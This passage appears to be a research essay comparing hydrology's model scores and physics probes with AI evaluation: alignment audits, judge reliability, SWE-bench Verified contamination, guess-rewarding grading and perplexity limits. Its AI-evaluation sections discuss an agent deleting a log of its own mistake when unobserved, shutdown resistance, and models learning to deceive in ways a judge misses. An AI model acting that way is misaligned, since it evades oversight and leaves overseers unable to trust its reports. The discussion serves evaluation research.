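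In 18 of the probes, the software runs the same case at least twice and compares the results. One of these probes keeps the rain the same and warms the air by 3 °C. Warmer air evaporates more water, so flow must fall by at least a tenth of the increase in evaporative demand. A model that ignores temperature could pass every single-run test but would fail this one.

Before accepting a probe, Li and colleagues check it against models with known answers. They built or collected 18 models that obey the relevant physics and 59 with a deliberate defect. One of the defective models gives the seasonal average whatever the weather. It resembles the calendar averages that reached an NSE of 0.83 on the Rhone, and it fails because its flow continues as usual through two years without rain. The water-balance probe perfectly separated the intact model from the one with the hidden 15% leak, although both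 had a high NSE:

| | NSE | Passes on the water-balance probe, out of 20 random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.97 | 20 |
| Model with the 15% leak | 0.93 | 0 |

One test case is not always enough to expose a defect. A model that can't produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day should fail a test that makes a storm ten times larger, but it passed in four of ten random cases. The probe therefore uses three cases and requires a model to pass all of them. Of the 120 possible sets of three from those ten cases, 116 include at least one that the model fails.

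Li and colleagues then tested 32 models, of which three conserve water exactly, 22 are other conventional models and seven use machine learning. Of the 28 models that could be tested on at least five probes, only the three exact ones passed all of theirs. The conventional models passed 76% of their probes and the machine-learning models 74%.

The study did not score the 32 models on NSE or KGE, so it can't show whether models with better fit scores also fail fewer probes. Nearly half of the combinations of model and probe had no result, usually because the model doesn't output a quantity the probe needs.

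No model failed the water balance check over the whole record, but some passed only because errors cancelled. The Xinanjiang model was within 2.5% of balance overall but failed the check in 133 of 1,316 separate rain events. The largest group of failures is less worrying. It came from a probe in which people withdraw 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years. Of the 27 models, 22 failed, 20 of them because the withdrawal did not change their output. Many of those models probably have no irrigation component, which is a gap in scope rather than a hidden fault.

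One of the machine-learning models is a publicly released neural network from the line behind a global flood-forecasting system. It outputs only flow, so it could take just 11 probes, and it failed six. These are some of its results:

| What changes | What physics requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest storm grows up to tenfold | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% runs off: fail |
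| The air is 3 °C warmer or cooler | Flow changes by at least 0.10 per unit of evaporative demand | 0.088: fail |
| A storm adds 120 mm of rain | Flow is never lower afterwards | Falls by up to 0.18 mm a day: fail |
| The weather record is hourly instead of daily | Total runoff agrees within 10% of the rain | 74% apart: fail |
| The soil is wetter before the same storm | Runoff rises | 16.4 mm more: pass |

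Some of these failures are more serious than others. On the warming probe, the flow moved in the right direction in all five cases, but slightly too weakly in three. The hourly result comes from feeding hourly data to a network that has no input for time-step length. The storm result is the most worrying for a flood forecaster, because the invented catchment could not have absorbed that much rain.

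Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model has violated physics or is making errors because its inputs are far outside its training data. They ran the network on an invented catchment and had to fill in some of the inputs themselves. With another model, one reasonable choice about a missing input changed two verdicts.

A different network had conservation of water built into its structure, but this did not ensure that it behaved correctly in other ways. Five versions saved at different points in training all kept the water balance to within 0.001%, yet each failed between two and six other probes. A version from early in training failed two, and one from much later failed six.

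### The case for overall scores

Gauch and colleagues defend the ordinary metrics. Many hydrologists distrust these metrics and prefer to judge a model by looking at its hydrograph, so the researchers tested whether experts see anything there that the metrics don't capture. On a website, 622 participants gave 14,586 ratings. For each rating, they compared two unlabelled simulations with the observed flow of a river in the Great Lakes region, then chose the better one or rated the two equally good or equally bad. The simulations came from 13 models and covered years that the modellers had not used for calibration.

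| Models | Share of comparisons won | Median KGE |
|---|---|---|
| One neural network, trained on all basins | 87% | 0.82 |
| Seven conventional models, calibrated basin by basin | 49–68% | 0.74–0.79 |
| Five conventional models, calibrated by region | 22–36% | 0.45–0.62 |

The experts' ranking of these groups matches the ranking by KGE, but the two rankings agree less closely within a group. GR4J, a simple conventional model, had the lowest KGE of the seven models calibrated basin by basin, but it won 67% of its comparisons, nearly the highest share in that group.

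Gauch and colleagues then trained one program to predict the experts' choices from 14 metrics, and another to predict them from the raw hydrographs. If experts consistently noticed something that the metrics leave out, the second program should have done better. The first was right 51% of the time and the second 50%. Always naming the most common answer would have scored 34%, so both programs had learned something.

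The experts agreed with one another only about half the time too. In a follow-up with repeated comparisons, one expert's answer matched another's 43% of the time and the majority view of the other experts 51% of the time. Their preferences could also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Only 66% of sets of three comparisons were consistent, compared with 48% for random answers. The researchers conclude that hydrologists should trust metrics more and keep visual inspection mainly as a "sanity check".

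An earlier survey of 150 hydrologists was more sceptical, concluding that no numerical criterion could replace expert judgement. It compared their choices with 60 criteria. Even the best criteria seldom agreed with more than about 60% of the choices, and the best match varied from expert to expert. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the survey tested whether one number could stand in for experts, and Gauch and colleagues agree that none can. They defend the 14 metrics as a set, which includes the three measures from the flow duration curve, the components of KGE and the timing of peaks.

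KGE best predicted the experts' choices overall and on high flows, and NSE on the logarithm of flow best predicted them on low flows. FLV was of little use, although hydrologists designed it for low flows. This may be partly because FLV does not detect errors that multiply every low flow by the same factor, which an expert would easily see on a plot.

The study's weakness is that it takes expert judgement as the standard. An expert looking at a hydrograph sees the same two lines that the metrics summarise, and neither approach reveals water that a model loses without reporting it. The agreement shows that metrics can replace visual inspection, which is useful because they are faster and give the same answer each time. It doesn't show that a model will respond correctly to a much larger storm. The model that experts and KGE both ranked first was a neural network of the same general type as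 the one that failed six of 11 probes, though the two were trained differently.

The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on the use. Someone forecasting next week's flow, in weather like that of the record, should rely on fit to years held back from calibration. Someone planning for a warmer climate or an unprecedented storm has few comparable years to check against, and so has more reason to use probes. But Li and colleagues say that passing is necessary for physical consistency, not sufficient for accurate predictions.

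### Audits that score many named behaviours

AI developers use something similar to a list of signatures. In an automated audit, one model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the target, the model under test. A judge then grades the transcript of their conversation. Petri, an audit tool from Anthropic, scores 38 named kinds of behaviour. According to *When No Benchmark Exists*, Petri's developers designed it to find problems quickly and broadly, and they caution that its scores are informative only in relative terms. Scores of 2 for one model and 3 for another are evidence of a difference, but neither number is a rate of misconduct in use.

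The same paper presents a simpler tool, SimpleAudit, for organisations that need to compare models before a suitable benchmark exists. The judge grades each scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The tool averages the grades, converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100 and separately reports the share of scenarios graded 0. A model with seven grades of 4 and one of 0 scores 87.5, and so does a model with four grades of 4 and four of 3, so the score alone doesn't show that the first model had a severe failure.

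Researchers used the tool to compare two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, in a trial for the Norwegian public sector. Which model was safer depended on the scenario category and the risk measure, and a single ranking would have hidden this.

Before trusting such scores, the researchers used the pairs mentioned earlier, of intact models and copies without refusals, to check that the tool responds to a known fault. With the larger auditors and judges, the probability that an intact model's run scored higher than an altered one's was at least 0.89 at each of three model sizes. They also estimated how strongly each part of the set-up influenced the score:

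| Source of variation | Partial η² with small local models as auditor and judge | With a GPT-5 model also in those roles |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test | 0.52 | about 0.46 |
| The auditor | 0.28 | about 0.39 |
| The judge | 0.25 | about 0.18 |

Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, so the columns don't add up to 1. The model under test mattered most, as it should. The auditor mattered too, and changing it also altered the differences between models. Hydrology has no equivalent, because a river gauge has no effect on which storms occur. If two developers use different auditors, they are in effect giving different tests, even if they publish scores under the same 38 names.

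Repeated runs also reduced error. For the intact models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the score from ten runs, compared with 0.9 points for nine runs. The researchers found that Petri also passes these checks. They stress that the checks show only that a tool responds more to the model than to noise, and that experts in a field still have to decide whether the score reflects safety in that field.

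### How much separate information the scores contain

A list of 38 scores may contain far fewer than 38 separate findings, because the same judge gives every grade after reading the same transcript. One alarming passage could raise the scores for deception, manipulation and disregard for the user together. Desai and colleagues found that a shared judge strongly affects benchmark rankings, which gives some support to this concern.

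The formula for grouped test items shows roughly how much correlation between dimensions reduces the reliability of their average. If each pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5 across models, the average of all 38 would be about as reliable as the average of two unrelated scores, because 38/(1 + 37 × 0.5) is 1.9. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about as reliable as the average of eight. A developer can calculate this from scores it already has, and publishing the correlations would let readers see which dimensions usually rise and fall together.

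Strongly correlated dimensions can still be worth reporting separately. Total flow and peak flow usually go wrong together too, and a modeller learns most from the river where only one of them does. Separate scores are useful if a specific fault changes a specific score, and establishing that takes an experiment. *HydroTuring* requires each of its 59 defective models to fail the intended criterion, but it requires only two of them to pass all the others. The model with the leak fails at least five probes. So even 37 probes built on physics don't give 37 separate diagnoses.

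The counterpart for an audit would be a set of models that each have one known fault, such as flattering users or concealing mistakes. A copy with its refusals suppressed is one such model, but it can validate only the dimensions that depend on refusal. Others may be harder to make, because training a model to have one narrow fault can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour, as happened with the model trained to write insecure code.

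### Prompts that differ in one feature

AI evaluators can also use the one-change experiment, which Li and colleagues adapted from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. CheckList includes invariance tests, in which a change should not affect the output, and directional tests, in which a change should shift the output in a particular direction. For an AI agent that handles personnel files, changing the name of the employee who asks for a salary list is an invariance test. Adding a manager's approval to the request is a directional test, because the agent should become more willing to help.

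A numerical example shows the gain over an ordinary failure rate. Suppose an agent can delete a log that records its own mistake. Evaluators run the task 200 times with a sentence in the prompt stating that staff review all logs, and 200 times with one stating that nobody does.

| Sentence in the prompt | Attempts | Deleted the log | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review all logs | 200 | 2 | 1% |
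| Nobody reviews the logs | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Both | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |

The overall rate of 3.5% doesn't explain why the agent deletes logs. The difference of five percentage points (95% interval about 1.4 to 8.6) suggests that the chance of being caught affects what it does. A developer would treat that very differently from random carelessness at the same overall rate.

In the shutdown experiments described earlier, most of the apparent self-preservation disappeared once the prompt made allowing shutdown a higher priority than the task. A clearer instruction should have had less effect on a model trying to preserve itself, so this drop is good evidence that ambiguous instructions caused much of the behaviour.

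Changing only one thing in a prompt is hard. The sentence about unreviewed logs might also imply that the logs are unimportant, and then deleting them would be sloppy but not evasive. Evaluators can try several wordings, or add a third version that says the logs are important and unreviewed.

River modellers also have to decide which inputs to change together. The flood-forecasting network takes both daily weather and long-term climate averages. Li and colleagues found that it responded more strongly to warming when they changed the averages to match the warmer daily weather than when they held them fixed. Holding the averages fixed makes sense if the test represents one warm spell, but not if it represents a warmer climate.

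### A symptom without an agreed mechanism

The comparison between signatures and named behaviours is weakest when it comes to causes. Gupta and colleagues distinguish correlative diagnosis from causal diagnosis, which they consider stronger. A correlative diagnosis, such as linking patterns in stock prices to public mood, relies on two things occurring together and needs no strong theory of why. A causal diagnosis uses theory to predict what each fault would look like. For example, percolation has a causal link to the slope of the flow duration curve, because sending more water into slow stores must make flow steadier.

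Most dimensions in an alignment audit have no such theory. A high score for deception could mean that the model is hiding a goal, that it states guesses as facts or that it misunderstood its role in the scenario. Each cause would need a different remedy, and there is no agreed account of how the other 37 scores would look in each case. Audit scores are therefore currently more useful for detecting a problem than for identifying its cause.

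The contrast with hydrology is less sharp than that suggests, because much of the hydrologists' evidence came from experiments on their models. Gupta and Wagener connected a signature with a parameter by changing the parameter in a model of the Blue River basin and observing how the signature changed. AI researchers can do the same where they know how to change one thing inside a model, as they do for refusal. They have found a direction in models' internal activity that largely controls refusal, and the altered copies in the audit study were made by removing it. A fall in refusals therefore has at least one known internal cause, although a model may also fail to refuse because it didn't recognise a request as harmful.

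Hydrologists also lose much of their advantage when the river model is a neural network, because it has no percolation parameter to adjust. The developer can see from a failed probe which law the network broke and by how much, but not which weights are responsible. The developer can retrain the network and test it again, or choose among saved versions, as Li and colleagues recommend. An AI developer with an audit report is in roughly the same position.

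The remaining gap between hydrology and AI evaluation is in how the right answer is determined. Physics determines that warmer air reduces flow and sets limits on how much. For most prompts, the correct change in an AI's behaviour comes from a developer's rules or from ordinary ethics, and people may disagree about it. Invariance tests avoid much of this problem, since people who can't agree on a theory of deception can still agree that an agent shouldn't use an employee's name to decide whether to show them the salary list. These alignment tests depend least on a known mechanism, but they detect only behaviour that varies when it shouldn't, so an agent that leaks the list to everyone would pass.

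A developer who doesn't know the mechanism behind a failure may also remove the symptom and leave the cause. One of the defective models in *HydroTuring* sets its stored water to whatever amount makes the budget balance. It always passes the balance check and fails the probe only because a second criterion requires the stores to stay within physical limits. A developer who trains a model against the transcripts that raised its deception score may get a model that deceives less, or one that deceives in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Li and colleagues warn that fresh test cases prevent memorising but not tuning to a published rule, so their software lets evaluators keep additional probes private. An alignment evaluator could similarly let developers train against some dimensions and scenarios, then test the model on others they never see.

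## Whether to keep a flawed common score

Hydrologists have known about many of these faults for decades, but NSE is still their most widely used score. The 1970 paper that introduced it had about 28,000 Google Scholar citations by early 2025, according to *When Are Models Useful?* (Koutsoyiannis, 2025). A common score is useful partly because everyone reports it, so finding a fault in it doesn't settle whether to drop it. AI developers now face the same choice with some of their own common scores.

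### How NSE became the standard

Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, studied the social reasons for NSE's success and concluded that it owes its position more to tradition than to any proof that it is technically better. As computers improved after 1970, hydrologists built more models and invented more ways to score them, and they needed to agree on a few. In 1990, a committee recommended NSE and two other metrics. One of the main developers of SWAT, a widely used model of water and land, adopted only NSE, which secured its dominance.

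The committee had recommended a set of metrics, each of which could expose faults that the others missed. That protection disappeared when one influential developer kept only one of them. The 2007 guidelines of Moriasi and colleagues, which Jeff Arnold of the SWAT team co-wrote, again recommended three statistics: NSE, the percentage error in total flow, and the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE) divided by the standard deviation of the observed flow. But the last of these equals $\sqrt{1-\text{NSE}}$, so the three statistics contain only two separate pieces of information.

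Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024) point out in an earlier conference abstract, *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, that acceptance by peers is a powerful argument for trusting a model, including in policy. A familiar score may therefore persuade readers more easily than a better but unfamiliar one. They also describe NSE as absent from neighbouring fields, which is too strong, since Koutsoyiannis cites examples from atmospheric science, statistics and data science.

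Many standards start this way. The history undermines the argument that hydrologists must have compared the options and picked the best, but it doesn't show that NSE is a bad score.

### Errors in physical units

Williams (2025) argues in *Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE for hydrologic model accuracy evaluation* that hydrologists should give up both scores. As Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, NSE and KGE mix up a model's accuracy with how much the river's flow varies, so hydrologists should instead report errors in physical units, such as RMSE or the mean absolute error.

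Clark and colleagues call these concerns valid and agree that hydrologists often report scores without interpreting them critically. But they argue that RMSE has the same fault. Rearranging the definition of NSE shows why:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma_o\sqrt{1-\text{NSE}}$$

At any given NSE, a river whose flow varies ten times as much has an RMSE ten times as large. Here is one model on two invented rivers, with flow in cubic metres per second:

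| | Steady river | Flashy river |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of observed flow | 2 | 20 |
| RMSE | 1 | 6 |
| NSE | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The model scores better on the steady river by RMSE and on the flashy one by NSE. Neither score separates the quality of the model from the difficulty of the river. If a flood wall on the flashy river has a margin of only 3, its engineer should worry about the typical error of 6, whatever the NSE is. A hydrologist who wants to know how much of the variation in flow the model reproduces will learn more from NSE, if the mean flow is a sensible baseline for that river.

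When hydrologists compare models on one river over one period, $\sigma_o$ is the same for all of them, so NSE and RMSE rank the models in the same order. The choice between these two scores matters only for comparisons across rivers or periods. KGE and the mean absolute error can give other rankings. If hydrologists published $\sigma_o$ in an extra column beside NSE, readers could work out the RMSE, which would settle much of this part of the dispute.

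Clark and colleagues also argue that NSE and KGE support standardised tests that let researchers compare models consistently. Hydrologists could get much of this benefit from any score they all used, but they need one without units to summarise many rivers. The average RMSE in the table is 3.5. Cutting the error on the flashy river by a tenth lowers that average by 0.3, while halving the error on the steady river lowers it by only 0.25. In a study of hundreds of basins, the largest and most variable rivers would dominate the average.

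Clark and colleagues' remaining objection, that Williams pays too little attention to earlier research, doesn't bear on whether Williams is right about the scores. They know the weaknesses of NSE and KGE. Clark was the lead author of the 2021 paper on the "abuse" of these metrics, and Knoben worked out the KGE score for always predicting the mean flow. Knoben also co-wrote Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*. On the evidence here, Williams is right that NSE is a poor measure of accuracy across rivers, and Clark and colleagues are right that RMSE doesn't solve the problem. Their case for comparability supports having a common score, but it doesn't show that NSE is the best one.

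### A defence of NSE itself

Koutsoyiannis makes that stronger claim, calling NSE the best available metric. He argues that NSE has a rigorous definition because it comes directly from the expected squared error, whereas KGE is a "rather arbitrary" combination of three useful indicators. KGE is also undefined when the observed mean is zero, because its bias ratio divides by that mean. The mean is often zero when researchers study departures from normal conditions.

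Koutsoyiannis illustrates what NSE can reveal by comparing rainfall from 37 climate models with a reconstruction of actual rainfall for 1940–2023. The models' yearly totals for the northern hemisphere had an average correlation of 0.31 with the reconstruction, which might pass for modest skill. But their average rainfall was so far off that their NSE was strongly negative, meaning that always guessing the reconstruction's mean would have been more accurate. He concludes that the models are no use for hydrology.

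That conclusion goes too far. These simulations don't start from the observed weather, so their wet and dry years shouldn't be expected to fall on the same dates as the observed ones, but NSE penalises the mismatch. The errors in average rainfall are a real fault, but researchers often correct for them before using the output.

Koutsoyiannis also concedes that NSE and KGE both fail when the data are far from a bell curve, as river flow usually is, and that modellers then need several criteria. In an artificial record with many high peaks, a smooth simulation had an NSE of only 0.02. When he transformed both series with a formula that compresses high values but barely changes low ones, the NSE rose to 0.48. He thinks such a model is still somewhat useful. But he chose the formula's setting to maximise a score on the same data, and a forecaster who needs to know the height of a flood can't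 use a compressed value.

Even Koutsoyiannis, the strongest defender of NSE, wants modellers to report other numbers with it. He suggests removing each month's normal level and spread before scoring, so that models don't earn credit for following the seasons. In earlier work, this lowered the NSE of some models from as high as 0.85 to below zero. He also proposes metrics with a parameter that gives extremes more weight as it increases. One compares the expected gap between the largest and smallest of $p$ randomly drawn errors with the same gap for observed values. It measures ordinary spread when $p$ is 2 and mostly the extremes when $p$ is 100.

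### A coding benchmark that OpenAI dropped

A benchmark can get worse with age, whereas NSE is a formula, so its faults are the same now as in 1970. SWE-bench Verified was a standard score for AI models that write software, and developers commonly reported it when they released a new model. For each task, the model is given a real bug report and the code from one of 12 open-source projects. It writes a fix, which passes only if it satisfies hidden tests.

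SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that contained vague descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. It gives two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

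One is that many tests still reject correct answers. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

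In one case, the tests failed any solution that didn't include a function named `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description. The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. But that is still about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for real improvement.

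The other reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the 12 projects are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI used a model to question three others for up to 15 turns about each problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark, as much as scores had risen in the previous six months.

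The two faults make each other worse. Nearly every model should fail a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention, but a model that has seen the original fix may know the name. The harder a task is to solve fairly, the more the result depends on memory. OpenAI competes with the other developers, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but its evidence counts against its own model too. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised each model's score, so nobody can subtract the effect.

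Memorised answers differ from NSE's fault mainly because they help some models more than others, by an unknown amount. On a given river, NSE divides every model's squared error by the same variance, so its fault doesn't favour any of them.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model that reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, kept the old benchmark but labelled it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks and upgraded its testing software in the same month that OpenAI abandoned the score. Keeping an old benchmark with a warning makes sense for comparing past models, but not for ranking new ones.

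### Grading that favours a guess

Sometimes the test items are fine and the scoring rule is at fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because of how people grade them. Most leading benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, however small $p$ is.

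Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ and simplifying gives $p>t$. A model does best by answering when its confidence is above the stated threshold and declining otherwise. These are the average points from answering, while declining always earns 0:

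| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point ($t$ = 0.5) | Lose 3 points ($t$ = 0.75) | Lose 9 points ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's summary of the paper reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer is enough to put the newer model ahead.

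Kalai and colleagues want existing leaderboards to change their scoring, because adding another test for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place. Suppose a developer cares equally about ten ordinary leaderboards and one new test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. On every test, its model is unsure of ten questions in a hundred and has a 20% chance of guessing each correctly. Guessing adds 2 points on each ordinary leaderboard and loses 6 on the new test, so the developer still gains 14 points overall by training the model to guess.

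Changing the rule has drawbacks. Evaluators must set the threshold by judging how bad a false answer is, and a medical adviser and a quiz game need different thresholds, which makes their leaderboards impossible to compare. The new total also mixes how many questions a model can answer correctly with how well it predicts whether its answers are right. Evaluators would also have to rerun the tests, because it would be unfair to penalize old answers given under rules that rewarded guessing.

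Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers avoids much of this problem, because any reader can then apply a different penalty, much as publishing $\sigma_o$ beside NSE helps readers interpret the score. But people would still rank models by the headline number, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the leaderboards themselves. For an alignment evaluator, the concern here is that a shared capability score may discourage honesty.

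### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new common score. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text (a token) in an enormous collection of writing. This stage is called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

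Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures, although they help its competitors. Under the plan that Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

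On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

There are good reasons to take the measure seriously. It has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power.

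Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, sets out. The measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary gives these figures, with a capability index from Anthropic's analysis:

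| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would not, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

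This is strong evidence against a limit on loss alone for models of that period, but weaker evidence for later ones. thezvi points out that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, so loss may now track capability more closely. The capability index is also an aggregate score and has the same problems as other aggregate scores.

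Comparing companies is harder still. Each measures loss on its own code, and some text is harder to predict, so readers can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. RMSE has the same problem when comparing two rivers. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Developers could partly fix this by all running the same public model on their own test text, measuring loss per character instead of per token, and publishing the gap between that model's loss and their own model's. This would provide a shared baseline, but it would not capture reinforcement learning.

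The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are harder to measure than loss. The rule also requires a developer to show that it can monitor its models well enough to go further. Perplexity can't measure that, so the developers would need a common score for monitoring too.

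### When to drop, repair or add to a score

A common score makes it harder for modellers to choose a flattering metric after seeing their results. At the Unica springs, the neural network scored better on NSE and the store model on KGE, so a researcher free to choose afterwards could have declared either one the winner. A common score also lets people compare results from different years and from teams that never worked together. Replacing the score loses some of these benefits, so the case for a replacement needs more than a list of the old score's faults.

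Dropping a common score is justified when its fault favours some of the models being compared and nobody can correct for it. SWE-bench Verified had reached that point for new models. NSE hasn't, because its faults are known and readers can often allow for them with a baseline and the standard deviation of the flow. An alignment benchmark would reach that point if only some developers had trained on its scenarios.

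Repairing a faulty scoring rule makes sense, but it usually makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose an audit gives successive models scores of 1.8 and 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The developer then adopts a stricter judge, which gives a third model 2.1. If the new judge also rescores the second model's transcripts at 2.4, the third model has improved, even though the reported score rose from 1.4 to 2.1. Weather services run old and new instruments side by side to make the same kind of comparison. Repairs can also miss a fault. The 2024 review of SWE-bench filtered out many faulty problems, but the answers to the remaining 500 were still public.

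When the main score is sound for some purposes, the easiest course is to report other numbers beside it, but this has failed in two ways in the history of NSE. People may stop reporting the added numbers, as happened with the other two metrics of 1990, or an added number may repeat what the main score already contains, as one of the 2007 statistics did. Evaluators can check for repetition with algebra or, for measured scores, with correlations across models. Whether people keep reporting the added numbers depends mostly on software. Most users will probably report only an overall misalignment score if that is all an evaluation tool prints by default, but they would have to deliberately leave out the baseline, the interval and the count of severe failures if the tool printed them on the same line.

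## Where rivers are a poor guide to AI models

Hydrologists argue about how to score a model's errors, but they seldom doubt that they can calculate those errors. A gauge gives them an observed flow for every day, and the river doesn't behave differently because the gauge is there. An alignment evaluator may have no comparable record of correct behavior, and the AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, so some of the hydrological advice transfers badly.

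### Scoring without a right answer

Even observed flow is partly an estimate. Most gauges record the water level, so hydrologists occasionally measure the flow on site and fit a curve that converts level to flow. They take few of these measurements during large floods, so the top of the curve is a guess. Suppose the flow is 10 times the level in metres raised to some power, and the measurements fit a power of 1.6 about as well as 1.8. At a level of 1 metre, both curves give 10 cubic metres per second. At 4 metres, they give 92 and 121. If the higher curve is right but the hydrologist uses the lower one, a perfect simulation of the flood will look 32% too high.

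A judge converts a transcript into a grade, much as the curve converts a level into a flow, and it can also be least reliable at the severe end. *When No Benchmark Exists* measured this for judges of different sizes. Its researchers had no answer key, which is why they relied on the three checks of SimpleAudit described earlier (a response to missing refusals, scores driven mainly by the model under test, and stability over repeated runs). To compare judges, they took GPT-5's grades as the reference and counted how often a smaller judge graded a severe failure as minor or as a pass:

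| Judge | Severe failures that it played down |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 44% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 or 122 billion parameters | About 10% |
| GPT-5, compared with its own grades | 4% |

The smallest judge is clearly unusable for safety work, and the larger two may be good enough. But the reference here is another AI model, whereas a flow curve is ultimately based on measurements of moving water. The researchers leave calibration against human judgement to future work.

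The larger judges mostly disagreed with GPT-5 by one step on the five-step scale, and seldom about whether a failure was severe. Differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. In the Norwegian public-sector trial, the researchers ran the model families Borealis and Gemma 3 through 36 scenarios, ten times each:

| Size in billions of parameters | Borealis's score out of 100 | Its lead over Gemma 3, in points | Difference in the share of severe failures, in points |
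|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 | 42.3 | 7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 | 43.7 | 6.0 | −7.5 |

Apart from the first row, where the lead is within the variation between runs, these results are decent evidence that Borealis does better on these scenarios overall. On the language scenarios, though, it had more severe failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The table doesn't show whether 43.7 is safe enough for a health service. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safer models scored so low that the differences between them shrank sharply.

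A tool that only counted refusals would probably pass all three checks, because it would consistently separate ordinary models from copies without refusals. But it would also give its top score to a model that refuses everything. The researchers suggest trying the method on deliberately bad scoring tools.

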